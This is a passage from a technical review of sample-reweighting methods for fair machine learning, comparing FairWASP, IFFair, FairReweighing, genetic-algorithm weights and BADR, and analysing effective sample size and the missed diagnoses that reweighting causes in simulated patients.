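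The method starts with one unit of mass on each original record and can move mass between records. Each move carries a penalty that depends on how different the two records are. A record's final weight is the mass it ends up with. The method seeks the moves that satisfy the parity limit with the lowest total penalty.

With n records, this problem has n² unknowns, one for each pair. Xiong and colleagues instead solve its dual, which has one variable, called a multiplier, for each parity constraint. The multipliers determine a bonus for each record that depends only on its group and label. Each unit of mass goes to the record with the largest bonus after subtracting a penalty for the move. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, there are at most eight multipliers, so the search is over at most eight numbers instead of n².

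Because each unit moves as a whole, the weights are whole numbers. A weight of 0 deletes a record, and a weight of 2 duplicates it, so the weighted data work with any learning algorithm, even one that does not accept weights. In the hiring example, the mass of an accepted man might move to the rejected man most similar to him. The method resembles Kamiran and Calders' preferential sampling, which also deletes and duplicates borderline records.

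Xiong and colleagues prove that fractional weights can do no better than whole-number weights if no unit of mass has two equally good destinations. They argue that such ties almost never occur, but the optimal dual variables often create one. For example, if the acceptance rate for 60 men must be exactly 48%, then 28.8 men must be accepted. The best solution splits one unit between two destinations, and whole-number weights do slightly worse. In a large dataset with some tolerance, this affects only a few records, so whole-number weights keep their practical advantage.

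The method is also fast. It took less than 5 seconds on simulated data with up to 12,800 records, while the commercial solvers Gurobi and Mosek exceeded a one-hour limit when there were more than 10,000 records. The method still has to compute the cost for every pair of records, which is about 2.4 billion pairs for the full Adult dataset.

Xiong and colleagues then trained a small neural network on Adult, German Credit, Communities and Crime, and a dataset on drug use, with ten random splits of each. They compared their method with four others, including Kamiran and Calders' weights, and report that it was consistently among the best at combining a high AUC with a small parity gap. The results appear only in plots, and the AUC axis for Adult ends below 0.8. Unweighted networks in other papers reach about 0.9 on Adult, so these classifiers seem to have been weak.

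The parity limit applies to labels and does not account for how features differ between groups. FairWASP therefore has the same weakness that the simple formula had in the example with part-time workers.

### Weights from the influence of each record

Unlike FairWASP, which needs no model, *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained model and estimates how each training record affects the two groups. It uses the influence function, which approximates, without retraining, how the model would change if one record were missing.

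Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on record z, G_a for the sum of these gradients over group a, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Up to a constant factor, removing z changes the total loss of group a by

I_a(z) = G_a · H⁻¹ g(z).

A negative value means the group would be better off without the record. Group 0 is the disadvantaged group and group 1 is the advantaged one. If I₀(z) is less than I₁(z), removing z helps the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one, or harms it less.

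IFFair has two versions. IFFair-Uniform selects the records whose removal would help group 0 and harm group 1. It gives them all the same weight between 0 and 1, chosen to reduce several fairness gaps without lowering performance too much. IFFair-Diverse considers every record with I₀ below I₁ and gives each its own weight. It removes as little total weight as possible while achieving a chosen share of the possible improvement and keeping the overall loss within a limit.

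IFFair-Diverse mostly keeps or deletes whole records instead of giving them partial weights. Its weights solve a linear optimization problem with two constraints, which always has a best solution where at most two weights lie strictly between 0 and 1. The result is similar to FAIR's but requires no adversary. Deleting many records also makes the method's approximation, which is accurate for a small change to one record, less reliable.

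Yang and colleagues tested 28 combinations of seven datasets and four fairness gaps. With logistic regression, IFFair-Uniform cut the gap by more than half in 17 combinations and IFFair-Diverse did so in 19. IFFair beat the competing methods in 254 of 304 comparisons, and in 85 of 106 with a neural network. For the network, the researchers computed influence only in the last layer, because inverting the Hessian requires a convex loss. The table shows the network's results for IFFair-Diverse.

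| Dataset | Parity gap before (points) | Parity gap after (points) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| German Credit | 13.5 | 4.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| Law school | 3.9 | 2.9 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| Adult | 19.3 | 17.3 | 84.2 | 84.1 |
| COMPAS | 16.0 | 8.4 | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| Communities and Crime | 43.2 | 38.2 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Medical spending | 11.6 | 7.1 | 85.2 | 85.2 |

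IFFair looks weaker on these figures than on its counts of wins. It barely lowers accuracy, but it leaves large parity gaps on Adult and on Communities and Crime. Weights inversely proportional to the size of each combination of group and label left smaller gaps on COMPAS (3.7 points) and on Communities and Crime (32.0 points), though accuracy fell to 59.2% and 74.4%, respectively. IFFair is therefore better suited to preserving a model's performance than to removing most of a gap.

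### Weights from estimated densities

The simple formula needs to count the records with each combination of group and label. Counting fails when the outcome is a number such as a grade average, or when the protected attribute is a number such as age, because an exact value may occur only once. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, replace the counts with estimated densities:

w(s, y) = ρ(s)ρ(y) / ρ(s, y).

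The method estimates each density ρ either by counting the records within a fixed radius or by placing a small bell curve on each record and adding the curves. With yes-or-no groups and labels, it gave exactly the same results as Kamiran and Calders' formula on German Credit and on a heart disease dataset.

Xi and Yu aim for separation, which extends equalized odds to numerical outcomes. Separation requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the predictions carry no information about the group. They measure separation with a ratio that equals 1 when it holds. The table shows their results for linear regression, averaged over 20 random splits. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains.

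| Task | Method | Separation ratio | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year law school grades | No weights | 1.240 | 0.526 |
| | Best of three competing methods | 1.096 | 0.518 |
| | FairReweighing, radius | 1.032 | 0.543 |
| Crime rate of a community | No weights | 1.579 | 0.626 |
| | Best of three competing methods | 1.130 | 0.553 |
| | FairReweighing, radius | 1.099 | 0.562 |

"Best" refers to the separation ratio. The improvement is large compared with no weights but less impressive compared with the competing methods, none of which targets separation, as Xi and Yu acknowledge. When they treated race as a percentage of the community's population, their measure of dependence fell from 0.205 to 0.011, but R² also fell from 0.632 to 0.532.

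Estimating the densities adds some error. In a simulation of 5,000 people's jumping ability, the separation ratio was 1.580 without weights, 1.027 with weights from the true densities, and 1.064 or 1.075 with weights from estimated densities, so most of the benefit remained. Density estimates usually get worse as the number of variables grows, so the method would be harder to use with many protected attributes at once.

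Xi and Yu prove that the weights ensure separation on the training data if the features are independent of the group among people with the same outcome. This assumption is very strong. If it holds, weights that make the outcome independent of the group also make the features independent of it. No discriminator could then tell the weighted groups apart, even from features and outcomes together, so an adversary would be unnecessary. Adversarial weights are worth considering precisely when people with the same outcome but different groups have different features, as they usually do.

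### Searching with repeated training

Saini and colleagues avoid such assumptions by trying out weights on the model itself. Their genetic algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2 and evaluates 1,000 sets over 50 generations. Each evaluation uses ten-fold cross-validation, so a run trains about 10,000 models. This is practical because each set contains few weights.

They compared evolved weights with equal weights and with the simple formula on 11 datasets, using random forests and 20 random splits. From each run of a method, they kept the models that no other model in that run beat on both performance and fairness. They scored the method by hypervolume, the area of the performance–fairness plane that these models dominate. A larger area means better trade-offs.

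| Performance measure | Fairness measure | Datasets on which evolved weights beat both alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 of 11 |
| AUC | Demographic parity | 7 of 11 |
| AUC | False negatives | 5 of 11 |
| Accuracy | False negatives | 2 of 11 |

The good results for parity may come partly from models that nobody would want to use. Giving every example with a favourable label a weight near zero produces a classifier that rejects everyone and so has no parity gap. Of the three methods, only the genetic algorithm can find such weights. Suppose equal weights give an accuracy of 85% and a gap of 20 points. The area is then 0.85 × (1 − 0.20), or 0.68. Adding a classifier that rejects everyone and is right 76% of the time raises the area to 0.83.

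Saini and colleagues recognise that a model can improve parity by treating some people worse. In their six-person example, the better-treated group's acceptance rate falls from 75% to 25%, while nobody in the other group is accepted before or after, so the parity gap shrinks from 75 to 25 percentage points. Accuracy stays at 67%, but one qualified person loses a favourable prediction.

A genetic algorithm uses only the scores of finished models. A gradient can reach good weights with much less training. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, use one in a method called BADR, which learns a single weight λ for each group. The problem has two levels:

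- The lower level trains the model to minimise Σλ_a F_a, where F_a is the average loss in group a.
- The upper level chooses the λ's, which add up to 1, to minimise any differentiable measure of unfairness.

At the lower level's solution, the effect of λ_a on the unfairness measure is

−∇Fair · H⁻¹ ∇F_a,

where ∇Fair is the gradient of the unfairness measure, ∇F_a is the gradient of the group's loss, and H is the Hessian of the weighted loss. This is the influence function again, applied to a whole group instead of a single record. IFFair computes influence once, whereas BADR keeps updating the model, the influence and the weights together.

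Tanji and colleagues want Pareto efficiency, meaning that no group's loss can fall without another's rising, so they do not let the weights depend on the label. Minimising a weighted sum of group losses guarantees Pareto efficiency under mild conditions, but adding a fairness penalty to the loss does not, as they show on three samples of US employment data.

The restriction also limits what the weights can achieve. In the hiring example, no choice of group weights changes the acceptance rates of 60% for men and 30% for women in the training data. With two groups there is only one number to choose, so trying a hundred values would be a reasonable alternative to the gradient. It might be safer, because the plots by Tanji and colleagues show several local minima. The gradient is more useful with many groups, and their experiments used up to 36.

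Unlike most adversarial training, the method is guaranteed to converge, but only for strongly convex losses such as regularised logistic regression. Even then, it may converge to weights that no small change can improve but that are not the best overall.

### Comparisons with adversarial weights

Tanji and colleagues compare BADR with minimax training, in which an adversary puts the weight on the group with the highest loss. Minimax training follows the same max-min principle as ARL, but it uses known groups and has no discriminator. The table gives averages over 102 datasets on employment and commuting, with sex as the protected attribute. The unfairness measure compares the model's predictions for similar people in different groups.

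| Group weights | Test accuracy (%) | Test unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.3 | 0.295 |
| All weight on one group | 75.9 | 0.318 |
| Minimax (adversarial) | 76.3 | 0.337 |
| Equal | 76.4 | 0.343 |
| Inversely proportional to group size | 76.3 | 0.347 |

BADR was fairer at almost the same accuracy, as expected, because it minimises the measure in the last column and minimax training does not. The result shows that an adversary with a different goal is a poor way to improve a chosen measure, but not that BADR would beat an adversary designed for that measure.

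There is less evidence for the other methods. The tests of IFFair include ARL, but only with logistic regression, and the published totals combine ARL's results with those of every other method compared. The tests of FairWASP, FairReweighing and evolved weights don't include adversarial weights.

| Method | Models trained to find the weights | Adversarial weights in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| FairWASP | None | None |
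| IFFair-Diverse | One | ARL |
| FairReweighing | None | None |
| Evolved weights | About 10,000 per run | None |
| BADR | One, updated together with the weights | Minimax group weights |

None of these five papers tests weights learned against a group discriminator or a Wasserstein critic. The closest comparison for those weights is still the one by Zhao and colleagues, which includes two reweighting methods without an adversary, adaptive sensitive reweighting and fairness with adaptive weights. They report that both methods need more computation than the Wasserstein-guided weights, so avoiding an adversary does not always reduce the computation needed to find weights.

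## How the weights change the data

Whichever method finds them, the weights reach later users as one number per record. A downstream learner, meaning any model later trained on the weighted data, responds as if the records came from a different population, with more of some kinds of people and fewer of others. If the weights average 1, this population has the distribution

p_w(x, s, y) = w · p(x, s, y),

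which extends to groups and labels what Ozery-Flato and colleagues define for features alone. The weights change how common each combination of features, group and label is. They change nothing within a record, and a combination that is absent from the original data is absent from the weighted data too.

### Weights and the probability of a label

A classifier estimates P(y|x), the probability of label y among people with features x. To find this probability in the weighted data, divide the weight of the records with features x and label y by the weight of all the records with features x:

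P_w(y|x) = P(y|x) · (average weight given x and y) / (average weight given x).

If the weights depend only on the features x, everyone with the same features has the same weight. The average weight of people with features x and label y then equals the average weight of all people with features x, so the label distribution in the weighted data, P_w(y|x), equals the original P(y|x). The proof requires a positive weight, because the weighted data contain no labels where the weight is zero.

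Feature-based weights can therefore correct representation but not biased labels. Suppose a dataset has too few older applicants. Weights based on age can restore their proper share, and a simple model that cannot fit everyone equally well will then fit them better. But if the employer accepted 20% of older applicants with a certain work history, and a fair employer would have accepted 50%, their acceptance rate in the weighted data is still 20%. Given enough data, a fully flexible model would make the same predictions with or without the weights.

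Kimura and Hino describe a theorem for correcting representation in datasets that are more likely to include some people than others. Weighting each person by one over their probability of inclusion recovers the full population, provided that inclusion depends on the recorded features and not also on the label. A lender's records could easily fail to meet this condition. The lender sees repayments only on the loans it granted, and if loan officers relied on impressions they did not write down, borrowers in the data may repay more often than rejected applicants with the same features would have.

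Kamiran and Calders' weights depend on group and label, so they do change P(y|x). Among the 100 applicants in the first section, accepted men have a weight of 0.80 and rejected men 1.30, which multiplies every man's odds of acceptance by 0.62. Accepted women have a weight of 1.60 and rejected women 0.743, which multiplies every woman's odds by 2.15.

| Chance of acceptance in the original data | Man's chance in the weighted data | Woman's chance in the weighted data |
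|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 48% |
| 60% | 48% | 76% |
| 80% | 71% | 90% |

This helps correct the data if the employer held women to a higher standard. If the employer treated equally qualified men and women alike, and the gap came only from their qualifications, the weights introduce a difference in treatment. Ionescu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for postpartum depression. If a minority group truly has more cases and doctors record them accurately, the weights lower the group's predicted risk and cause missed diagnoses. If doctors screen the group less and therefore miss many of its cases, the weights may partly correct the records.

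The same kind of proof shows that these weights preserve P(x|s,y), the distribution of features within each combination of group and label. For example, accepted women are as likely to work part time after weighting as before. This is why the formula could equalise acceptance rates in the first section and still leave a large gap in the classifier's predictions.

Weights that depend on features and group are an intermediate case. They leave P(y|x,s) unchanged, but a model that is not given the group learns a probability averaged over men and women with the same features. The weights change the proportions of men and women in that average. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women from the example with types a and b, 80 of the men and 50 of the women are type a. The weights of 0.625 and 2.5 apply only to the men.

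| Type | Men accepted | Women accepted | Pooled rate, unweighted | Pooled rate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 70% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| b | 40% | 20% | 26% | 30% |

The pooled rate for type b rises because men now make up half of that type. Weights of this kind cannot move the rate outside the range of 20% to 40%. They can reduce the influence of one group's biased labels by increasing the influence of the other group's, but this stops working if the learner can infer sex from other features, because it can then learn the two rates separately.

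The methods in the earlier sections differ in what their weights depend on.

| Weights depend on | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Features | FAIR's weighting network | P(y\|x) |
| Features and group | Wasserstein-guided weights | P(y\|x,s) |
| Group and label | Kamiran and Calders' formula | P(x\|s,y) |
| Features and label | ARL | Neither P(y\|x) nor P(x\|y), in general |

On the Adult dataset, ARL's weights were near 4 for high earners and near 1 for many others. Where this pattern holds, the weights multiply the odds of a high income by about four, so a true chance of 20% looks like about 50%. A learner trained with these weights may still rank people correctly, but its scores can't be read as probabilities.

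*Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* expresses the hope that its weights will "slightly alter the underlying causal mechanism". On the Adult dataset, the weights seem to depend only on race, native country and age, and weights that depend only on these variables can't alter that mechanism.

### Effective sample size

Uneven weights also make estimates less precise. The effective sample size from the last section, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this loss and follows from the variance of a weighted average. If independent outcomes each have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², the same as an unweighted average of (Σw)²/Σw² outcomes.

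| Weighted records | Number | Σw | Σw² | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 100 | 109.8 | 91 |
| Men | 60 | 60 | 63.6 | 57 |
| Women | 40 | 40 | 46.2 | 35 |
| Source group with types a and b | 100 | 100 | 156.3 | 64 |

The women lose a larger share than the men because their acceptance rate of 30% is further from the overall rate of 48%, so their weights have to be more uneven.

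A weight budget limits the loss. If n weights average 1 and satisfy Σ(w − 1)² ≤ T·n, expanding the square gives Σw² ≤ (1 + T)·n. Since Σw = n, the effective sample size is at least

n / (1 + T).

A budget of 0.25 keeps at least 80% of the sample, the causal method's budget of 1.5 keeps at least 40%, and a budget of 5 keeps at least one sixth. These are worst cases, but methods that minimise a linear score usually use the whole budget, so the actual loss is usually close to the limit.

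The guarantee is weaker for the method of Zhao and colleagues, whose m majority weights add up to the size n of the minority. The same calculation gives the majority an effective sample size of at least n/(T + n/m). With T = 5, this minimum is about 55 for the men in a batch of 700 men and 300 women, and about 20 for the men in a batch of 900 men and 100 women. The women all have a weight of 1, so the 100 women in the second batch still count as 100, and the larger group can end up with the smaller effective sample size. Repeated training rounds may reduce this effect, since different men can have the large weights at different times.

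Flattening the weights can keep more of the sample. Kimura and Hino describe raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but improves stability. In the example with types a and b, taking square roots (λ = 0.5) and rescaling increases the effective sample size from 64 to 90. Type b then makes up a third of the weighted source instead of half.

Matching on many features reduces the effective sample size especially sharply. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that adding a feature can never raise the share of the sample that remains effective under the ideal weights. They also show that if two groups' features are independent and normally distributed, and the groups' averages differ by λ standard deviations on each of d features, the share is exp(−dλ²). With a difference of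 half a standard deviation, this is 78% for one feature, 8% for ten and 0.7% for twenty.

Maia Polo and Vicente also adapt a bound on the difference between a model's weighted training error and its error in the target population. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective share, so it doubles when the share falls to a quarter of its previous value. In experiments on ten public datasets, decision trees trained with the true weights often did worse than trees trained on a few selected features with estimated weights. These experiments show a bad case, because the researchers added irrelevant features to most of the datasets and kept the simulations in which the mismatch did the most damage. Still, the results are a reason to leave irrelevant features out of the discriminator's input, but a downstream learner may use the omitted features to tell the groups apart.

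The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, object that it ignores which quantity is being estimated, so the same weights can work well for one average but badly for another. For example, the 40 women's effective size of 35 is of little use for judging their weighted acceptance rate, which the formula sets equal to the overall rate of all 100 applicants. It also doesn't apply to the features of accepted women, for which there are only 12 records however large their weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) adds that the measure is unreliable when the weights have a heavy tail, meaning that a few are enormous.

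### Missing and rare records

Reweighting cannot add a kind of record that one group lacks. Statisticians call this problem missing overlap, and it limits how far reweighting can lower the adversary's accuracy. If 10% of the women are of a kind that no man in the data belongs to, a flexible enough adversary will always recognise them, and its best balanced accuracy cannot fall below 55%.

Reweighting helps little when a group has only one record of a given kind. Suppose one of the 60 men works part time. To match the women, 60% of whom work part time, he would need a weight of 36 out of the men's total of 60, and the men's effective sample size would fall to 2.8. A budget of 0.25 would limit his weight to 4.8, so part-time work would account for only 8% of the men's weight. The budget keeps the learner from depending on one man, but the groups still differ widely in their share of part-time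 work. The alternatives are to collect more data or to compare only the kinds of people that both groups contain, which excludes most of these women.

Combining protected attributes quickly produces small groups. If 40% of 1,000 applicants are women, 15% belong to an ethnic minority and 10% are disabled, and the three attributes are unrelated, about six applicants are disabled women from the minority. Even if the employer accepts 20% of such applicants in the long run, there is a 26% chance that it accepted none of these six. Kamiran and Calders' formula would then divide by zero, and no other weights could raise the group's acceptance rate above zero. If the employer accepted one of the six and 48% of all applicants, she would have a weight of 2.88 and be the learner's only example of an accepted applicant from her group.

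Extra weight increases a small group's influence without adding information about it. With 900 men and 100 women, a weight of 9 for each woman gives the two groups equal influence. A rate near 50% still has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points among the women and 3 among the men. The margin for an average over the whole dataset gets wider, because the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 360.

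Changing or adding records can do more than reweighting them. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate how a model's unfairness would change if a training record had a different label, group or feature. They use the influence function, which earlier work applied to removing or reweighting records. To change a person's group, they train a generator that turns, say, a woman's features into those of a similar man, and then use the existing model to predict his label. This can fill gaps in the data that reweighting cannot, but the generated features may be wrong, and if the existing model is biased, the new labels may be too.

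Weighting also avoids altering customers' or patients' attributes or labels, which Xiong and colleagues point out may be unethical or even illegal in finance and healthcare. Nor does it require keeping separate modified copies of large datasets, which they note can be costly.

### Distance to the original data as a measure of usefulness

*Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* treats a smaller Wasserstein distance between the reweighted and original data as better utility for later tasks. FairWASP minimises this distance too, but Xiong and colleagues describe its link to later performance more cautiously, as a theoretical intuition.

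A small distance between the weighted and original data limits how much higher the average loss on the original data can be when a model is chosen using the weighted data. Let W be this distance, and suppose that every candidate model's loss changes by at most K per unit of distance between two records. Let A be the best model on the original data and B the best on the weighted data. Each model's average loss differs by at most K·W between the two datasets, and B's average loss on the weighted data is no higher than A's. Therefore, B's average loss on the original data is at most 2K·W higher than A's.

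The guarantee is often too weak to help. The causal weights have a distance of 0.71 on Adult, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the bound is informative only if K is below 0.7. A yes-or-no classifier has no general K, as with the earlier bound on the parity gap. The distance also depends on the units of the features and on the distance assigned to two records that differ only in their labels.

Some kinds of damage hardly affect the distance at all:

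- If a dataset consists of pairs of identical records, giving one record in each pair a weight of 2 and the other 0 leaves the distance at zero. The distribution is the same, but if the records describe different people, half of the independent evidence has gone.
- Deleting the six disabled minority women from the 1,000 applicants, and moving their weight to other records five units away, gives a distance of only 0.03. A learner would have no data on them.

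The distance also doesn't show whether P(y|x) has changed. The kind of change matters more than its size for learning the correct P(y|x), although Xiong and colleagues warn that weights which alter the distribution significantly may prevent a model from learning it. In the example with types a and b, the weights shift 30% of the source's mass from a to b but don't change each type's acceptance rate among men. Kamiran and Calders' weights shift only 14.4% of the applicants' mass, but they raise the women's acceptance rate from 30% to 48%.

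The published accuracy figures do not establish whether keeping the data closer to the original makes classifiers more accurate. In the causal paper's tests on Adult, propensity weighting left the data further from the original than CFGAN did. All four classifiers were slightly more accurate with propensity weighting, but the differences were smaller than the standard errors. A small distance is also not enough on its own, because an unchanged dataset has a distance of zero and all of its original bias. Distance is useful for choosing between two sets of weights that are equally fair, preferably alongside the effective sample size of each group.

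### Sampling or weighting the loss

A later user can put the weights into the loss or draw a new dataset in which each record's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. The two are equivalent on average, but a single draw adds noise, as Xiong and colleagues note. If 100 records are drawn with replacement from the 100 weighted applicants, the expected number of accepted women is 19.2, but any number from 11 to 27 would be unsurprising. A typical draw leaves out about 38 of the applicants and has a parity gap of about 8 points, although the weighted data have none.

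Drawing a fixed number from each combination of group and label removes most of this noise. With 29 accepted and 31 rejected men, and 19 accepted and 21 rejected women, the gap in acceptance rates is under one point. When weights vary from record to record, rounding each one up or down at random is a similar remedy, so a record with a weight of 1.6 appears once or twice. FairWASP's weights are whole numbers and need no rounding.

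The effective sample size has to be computed before the draw, because afterwards every row has a weight of 1 and the formula returns the number of rows. Elvira and colleagues point out that this happens even if all the rows are copies of one record. Using the number of copies of each applicant as a weight gives an effective size of about 48 for a typical draw of 100, compared with 91 for the original weights. A draw of 1,000 raises it to about 84.

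However, sampling has an advantage when a model learns from small batches. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) attribute this advantage to more stable training. They analyse simple examples and report experiments in regression, classification and the evaluation of decision policies. Intuitively, a record with a weight of 20 seldom appears in a batch, but when it does, it affects the update as much as 20 ordinary records. Sampling replaces these occasional large updates with frequent small ones. For neural networks, a sensible compromise is to keep the full dataset and draw each new batch in proportion to the weights, so that no record is permanently lost.

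The data has to be split into training and test sets before the sampling, or copies of one person can end up in both. The total weight matters if the loss includes a penalty on large parameters, because halving all the weights doubles the relative strength of the penalty. Rescaling the weights to average 1 avoids this.

### What to document

Weights are meaningless without an account of their purpose. A later user needs at least the following:

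- the method and its settings, including the budget, and the version of the dataset
- the variables that the discriminator received, and whether the label was one of them
- the definition of the protected groups, and the population or fairness measure that the weights aim for
- the total weight and effective sample size of each combination of group and label, along with the largest weight and the number of zeros
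- the combinations for which there are no records.

The second item tells the user which probabilities the weights preserve. The fourth shows whether a method has achieved parity by nearly deleting someone.

Weights can also reveal what the dataset's owner meant to hide. Among the 100 applicants, a weight of 1.60 identifies an accepted woman, even if the owner has removed the column for sex. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, every minority record has a weight of exactly 1. The weight column therefore needs the same protection as the attribute it reveals. It must also stay out of the model's features, since a weight of 1.60 would give the model both the applicant's sex and the employer's decision.

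## What models trained on the weighted data do

A classifier trained on weighted data makes decisions in a population where those weights don't apply, so it can have no parity gap on the weighted data and still have a large one in use. Weights therefore help only if they change the rule the classifier learns, and how much they change it depends on the learning algorithm. A logistic regression can shift its predictions for a whole group, a large neural network may gradually return to the rule it would have learned without weights, and some algorithms ignore weights.

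### Missed cases in a simulation

Ionescu and colleagues tested Kamiran and Calders' weights on simulated patients, whose labels are accurate by construction. Each dataset had 10,000 people in two groups, A and B. The classifiers received each person's group and three features unrelated to group.

In the simulation, Ionescu and colleagues made group A either 20% or 50% of the data and set its prevalence, the share of people who have the condition, to about 7%, 10% or 13.5%. Prevalence in group B was always about 10%. They ran 3,000 repetitions for each of the six combinations, training on 70% of the records and testing on the rest. They trained six classifiers with and without weights, and counted a patient as positive if the estimated probability was at least 50%.

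When the two groups had the same prevalence, the weights made almost no difference. When prevalence differed, the weights narrowed the gaps between the groups, but partly because the models missed more cases in the group with the higher prevalence. The table shows that group's results under logistic regression.

| Group with the higher prevalence | Positive predictions before (%) | Positive predictions after (%) | Rise in false negative rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
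|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20% of the data | 12.6 | 11.1 | 6.1 | 82 |
| A, half of the data | 12.6 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 48 |
| B, half of the data | 8.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 53 |
| B, 80% of the data | 8.5 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 20 |

The minority in the first row did worst, with its false negative rate rising from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the groups' rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but 74% of the narrowing came from the rise in the minority's rate and the rest from a fall in the majority's. In a population of 10,000, these rates imply about 16 more missed cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority, so the total hardly changed.

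When the minority had the lower prevalence, it benefited instead. Its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0.

The same pattern appeared with other classifiers, although its size varied.

| Classifier | Minority with higher prevalence | Majority with higher prevalence | Minority with lower prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.1 | +2.0 | −11.2 |
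| Logistic regression with a penalty | +6.2 | +2.1 | −11.5 |
| Small neural network | +5.8 | +1.9 | −10.9 |
| Random forest | +5.0 | +1.4 | −7.5 |
| Decision tree | +4.5 | +2.3 | −4.3 |
| Gradient boosting | +3.9 | +1.4 | −5.4 |

The decision tree results are a reason not to weight data by default. Without weights, the tree's false negative rates for the majority and a higher-prevalence minority differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Weighting created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

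Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier in every condition. Someone who checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would conclude that the weights had improved fairness with no downside.

### Why small groups shift more

The weights multiply a group's odds of a positive label by the ratio of its two weights, w(s,1)/w(s,0). Substituting Kamiran and Calders' formula, P(s) cancels and leaves the overall odds divided by the group's own odds. On the logarithmic scale that logistic regression uses, the group's predictions therefore move by

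shift = logit P(y = 1) − logit P(y = 1 | s),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). Groups with above-average prevalence move down, and groups with below-average prevalence move up.

The overall prevalence is the average of the two groups' prevalences, weighted by group size, so the smaller group's prevalence has to move further to reach it. If one group makes up 20% of the data and the other 80%, the smaller group's prevalence differs from the overall prevalence by four fifths of the gap between the groups, and the larger group's differs by one fifth.

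A downward shift has the same effect as raising the threshold for that group. The next table gives the threshold on the original probabilities that would produce the same decisions.

| Group | Own prevalence | Overall prevalence | Shift in log-odds | Equivalent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, higher prevalence | 13.5% | 10.7% | −0.26 | 57% |
| Half of the data, higher prevalence | 13.5% | 11.75% | −0.16 | 54% |
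| Half of the data, higher prevalence | 10% | 8.5% | −0.18 | 54% |
| Majority, higher prevalence | 10% | 9.4% | −0.07 | 52% |
| Minority, lower prevalence | 7% | 9.4% | +0.32 | 42% |

Without weights, the classifier would label a minority patient with an estimated risk of 55% as positive. A shift of −0.26 lowers the estimate to 48%, and the classifier predicts that the patient is healthy.

This also explains why accuracy barely changed. The patients who lose a positive prediction had estimated risks between 50% and 57%, so slightly more than half of them are ill. For every 100 such patients, the classifier now misses about 53 cases and avoids about 47 false alarms. That is a net increase of only about six errors, although in medicine a missed case and a false alarm seldom matter equally.

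The harm depends on more than the size of the shift. In the two conditions with equal-sized groups, the shifts were nearly the same, but the false negative rate rose by 3.6 points for one group and 5.3 for the other. Ionescu and colleagues attribute the difference to how many of a group's cases lie close to the threshold.

The formula also explains why the weights cut the parity gap only from 4.1 to 2.1 points when group A had the higher prevalence. Among people with the same other features, belonging to group A raised the log-odds by 0.7, but the weights remove only 0.34, which is the difference in log-odds between prevalences of 13.5% and 10%.

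The formula is exact only for large samples and for an unpenalised logistic regression of the correct form that includes the group as a feature. Hospitals often leave race out of their models. The classifier then has to infer the group from other features, and Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects may be less predictable. They did not test real data, thresholds other than 50%, or combinations of protected attributes. Small groups and extreme weights might make the effect larger for such combinations.

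### Undercounted cases and other kinds of weights

The shift can be a correction if the labels miss some of a group's cases. Suppose the minority's true prevalence is 13.5%, but doctors diagnose only about half of its cases, so the records show 7%. Because 7% is below the average recorded prevalence, the weights raise the group's predicted risk, which moves it closer to the true risk. But they raise the log-odds by only 0.32, and moving from 7% to 13.5% takes 0.73. The correction is too small because the formula uses the average prevalence in the records, not the group's true prevalence.

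Ionescu and colleagues therefore recommend these weights mainly when the groups should receive positive predictions at the same rate and there is evidence that one group receives too many and another too few. Setting a separate threshold for each group could directly target equal false negative rates, but the simulation did not include this option.

Nobody has repeated the simulation with adversarial weights, but part of the argument carries over. For any weights, a flexible learner that knows the group shifts its log-odds for people with features x in group s by

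ln [(average weight of their positive records) / (average weight of their negative records)].

ARL's weights on Adult quadruple the odds of a high income in the training data for both men and women, so the trained model makes fewer false negatives and more false positives. Wasserstein-guided weights do not depend on the label, so they do not cause this shift.

If the discriminator receives the labels and the weights keep it from telling the groups apart, both groups have the same prevalence in the weighted data, so the prevalence of at least one group must change. Which one changes depends on the target. If every minority record keeps a weight of 1, the minority's prevalence stays the same and the majority's changes. In the first condition above, this would avoid the extra missed cases in the minority but cause more false alarms in the majority.

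The choice of target group thus partly determines who bears the cost, and papers on adversarial weights should report error rates for both groups.

### Why weights fade in large networks

Weights matter when a model cannot fit every training record correctly, because they determine which records it gets wrong. A large neural network can often fit them all, which leaves no training errors for the weights to redistribute.

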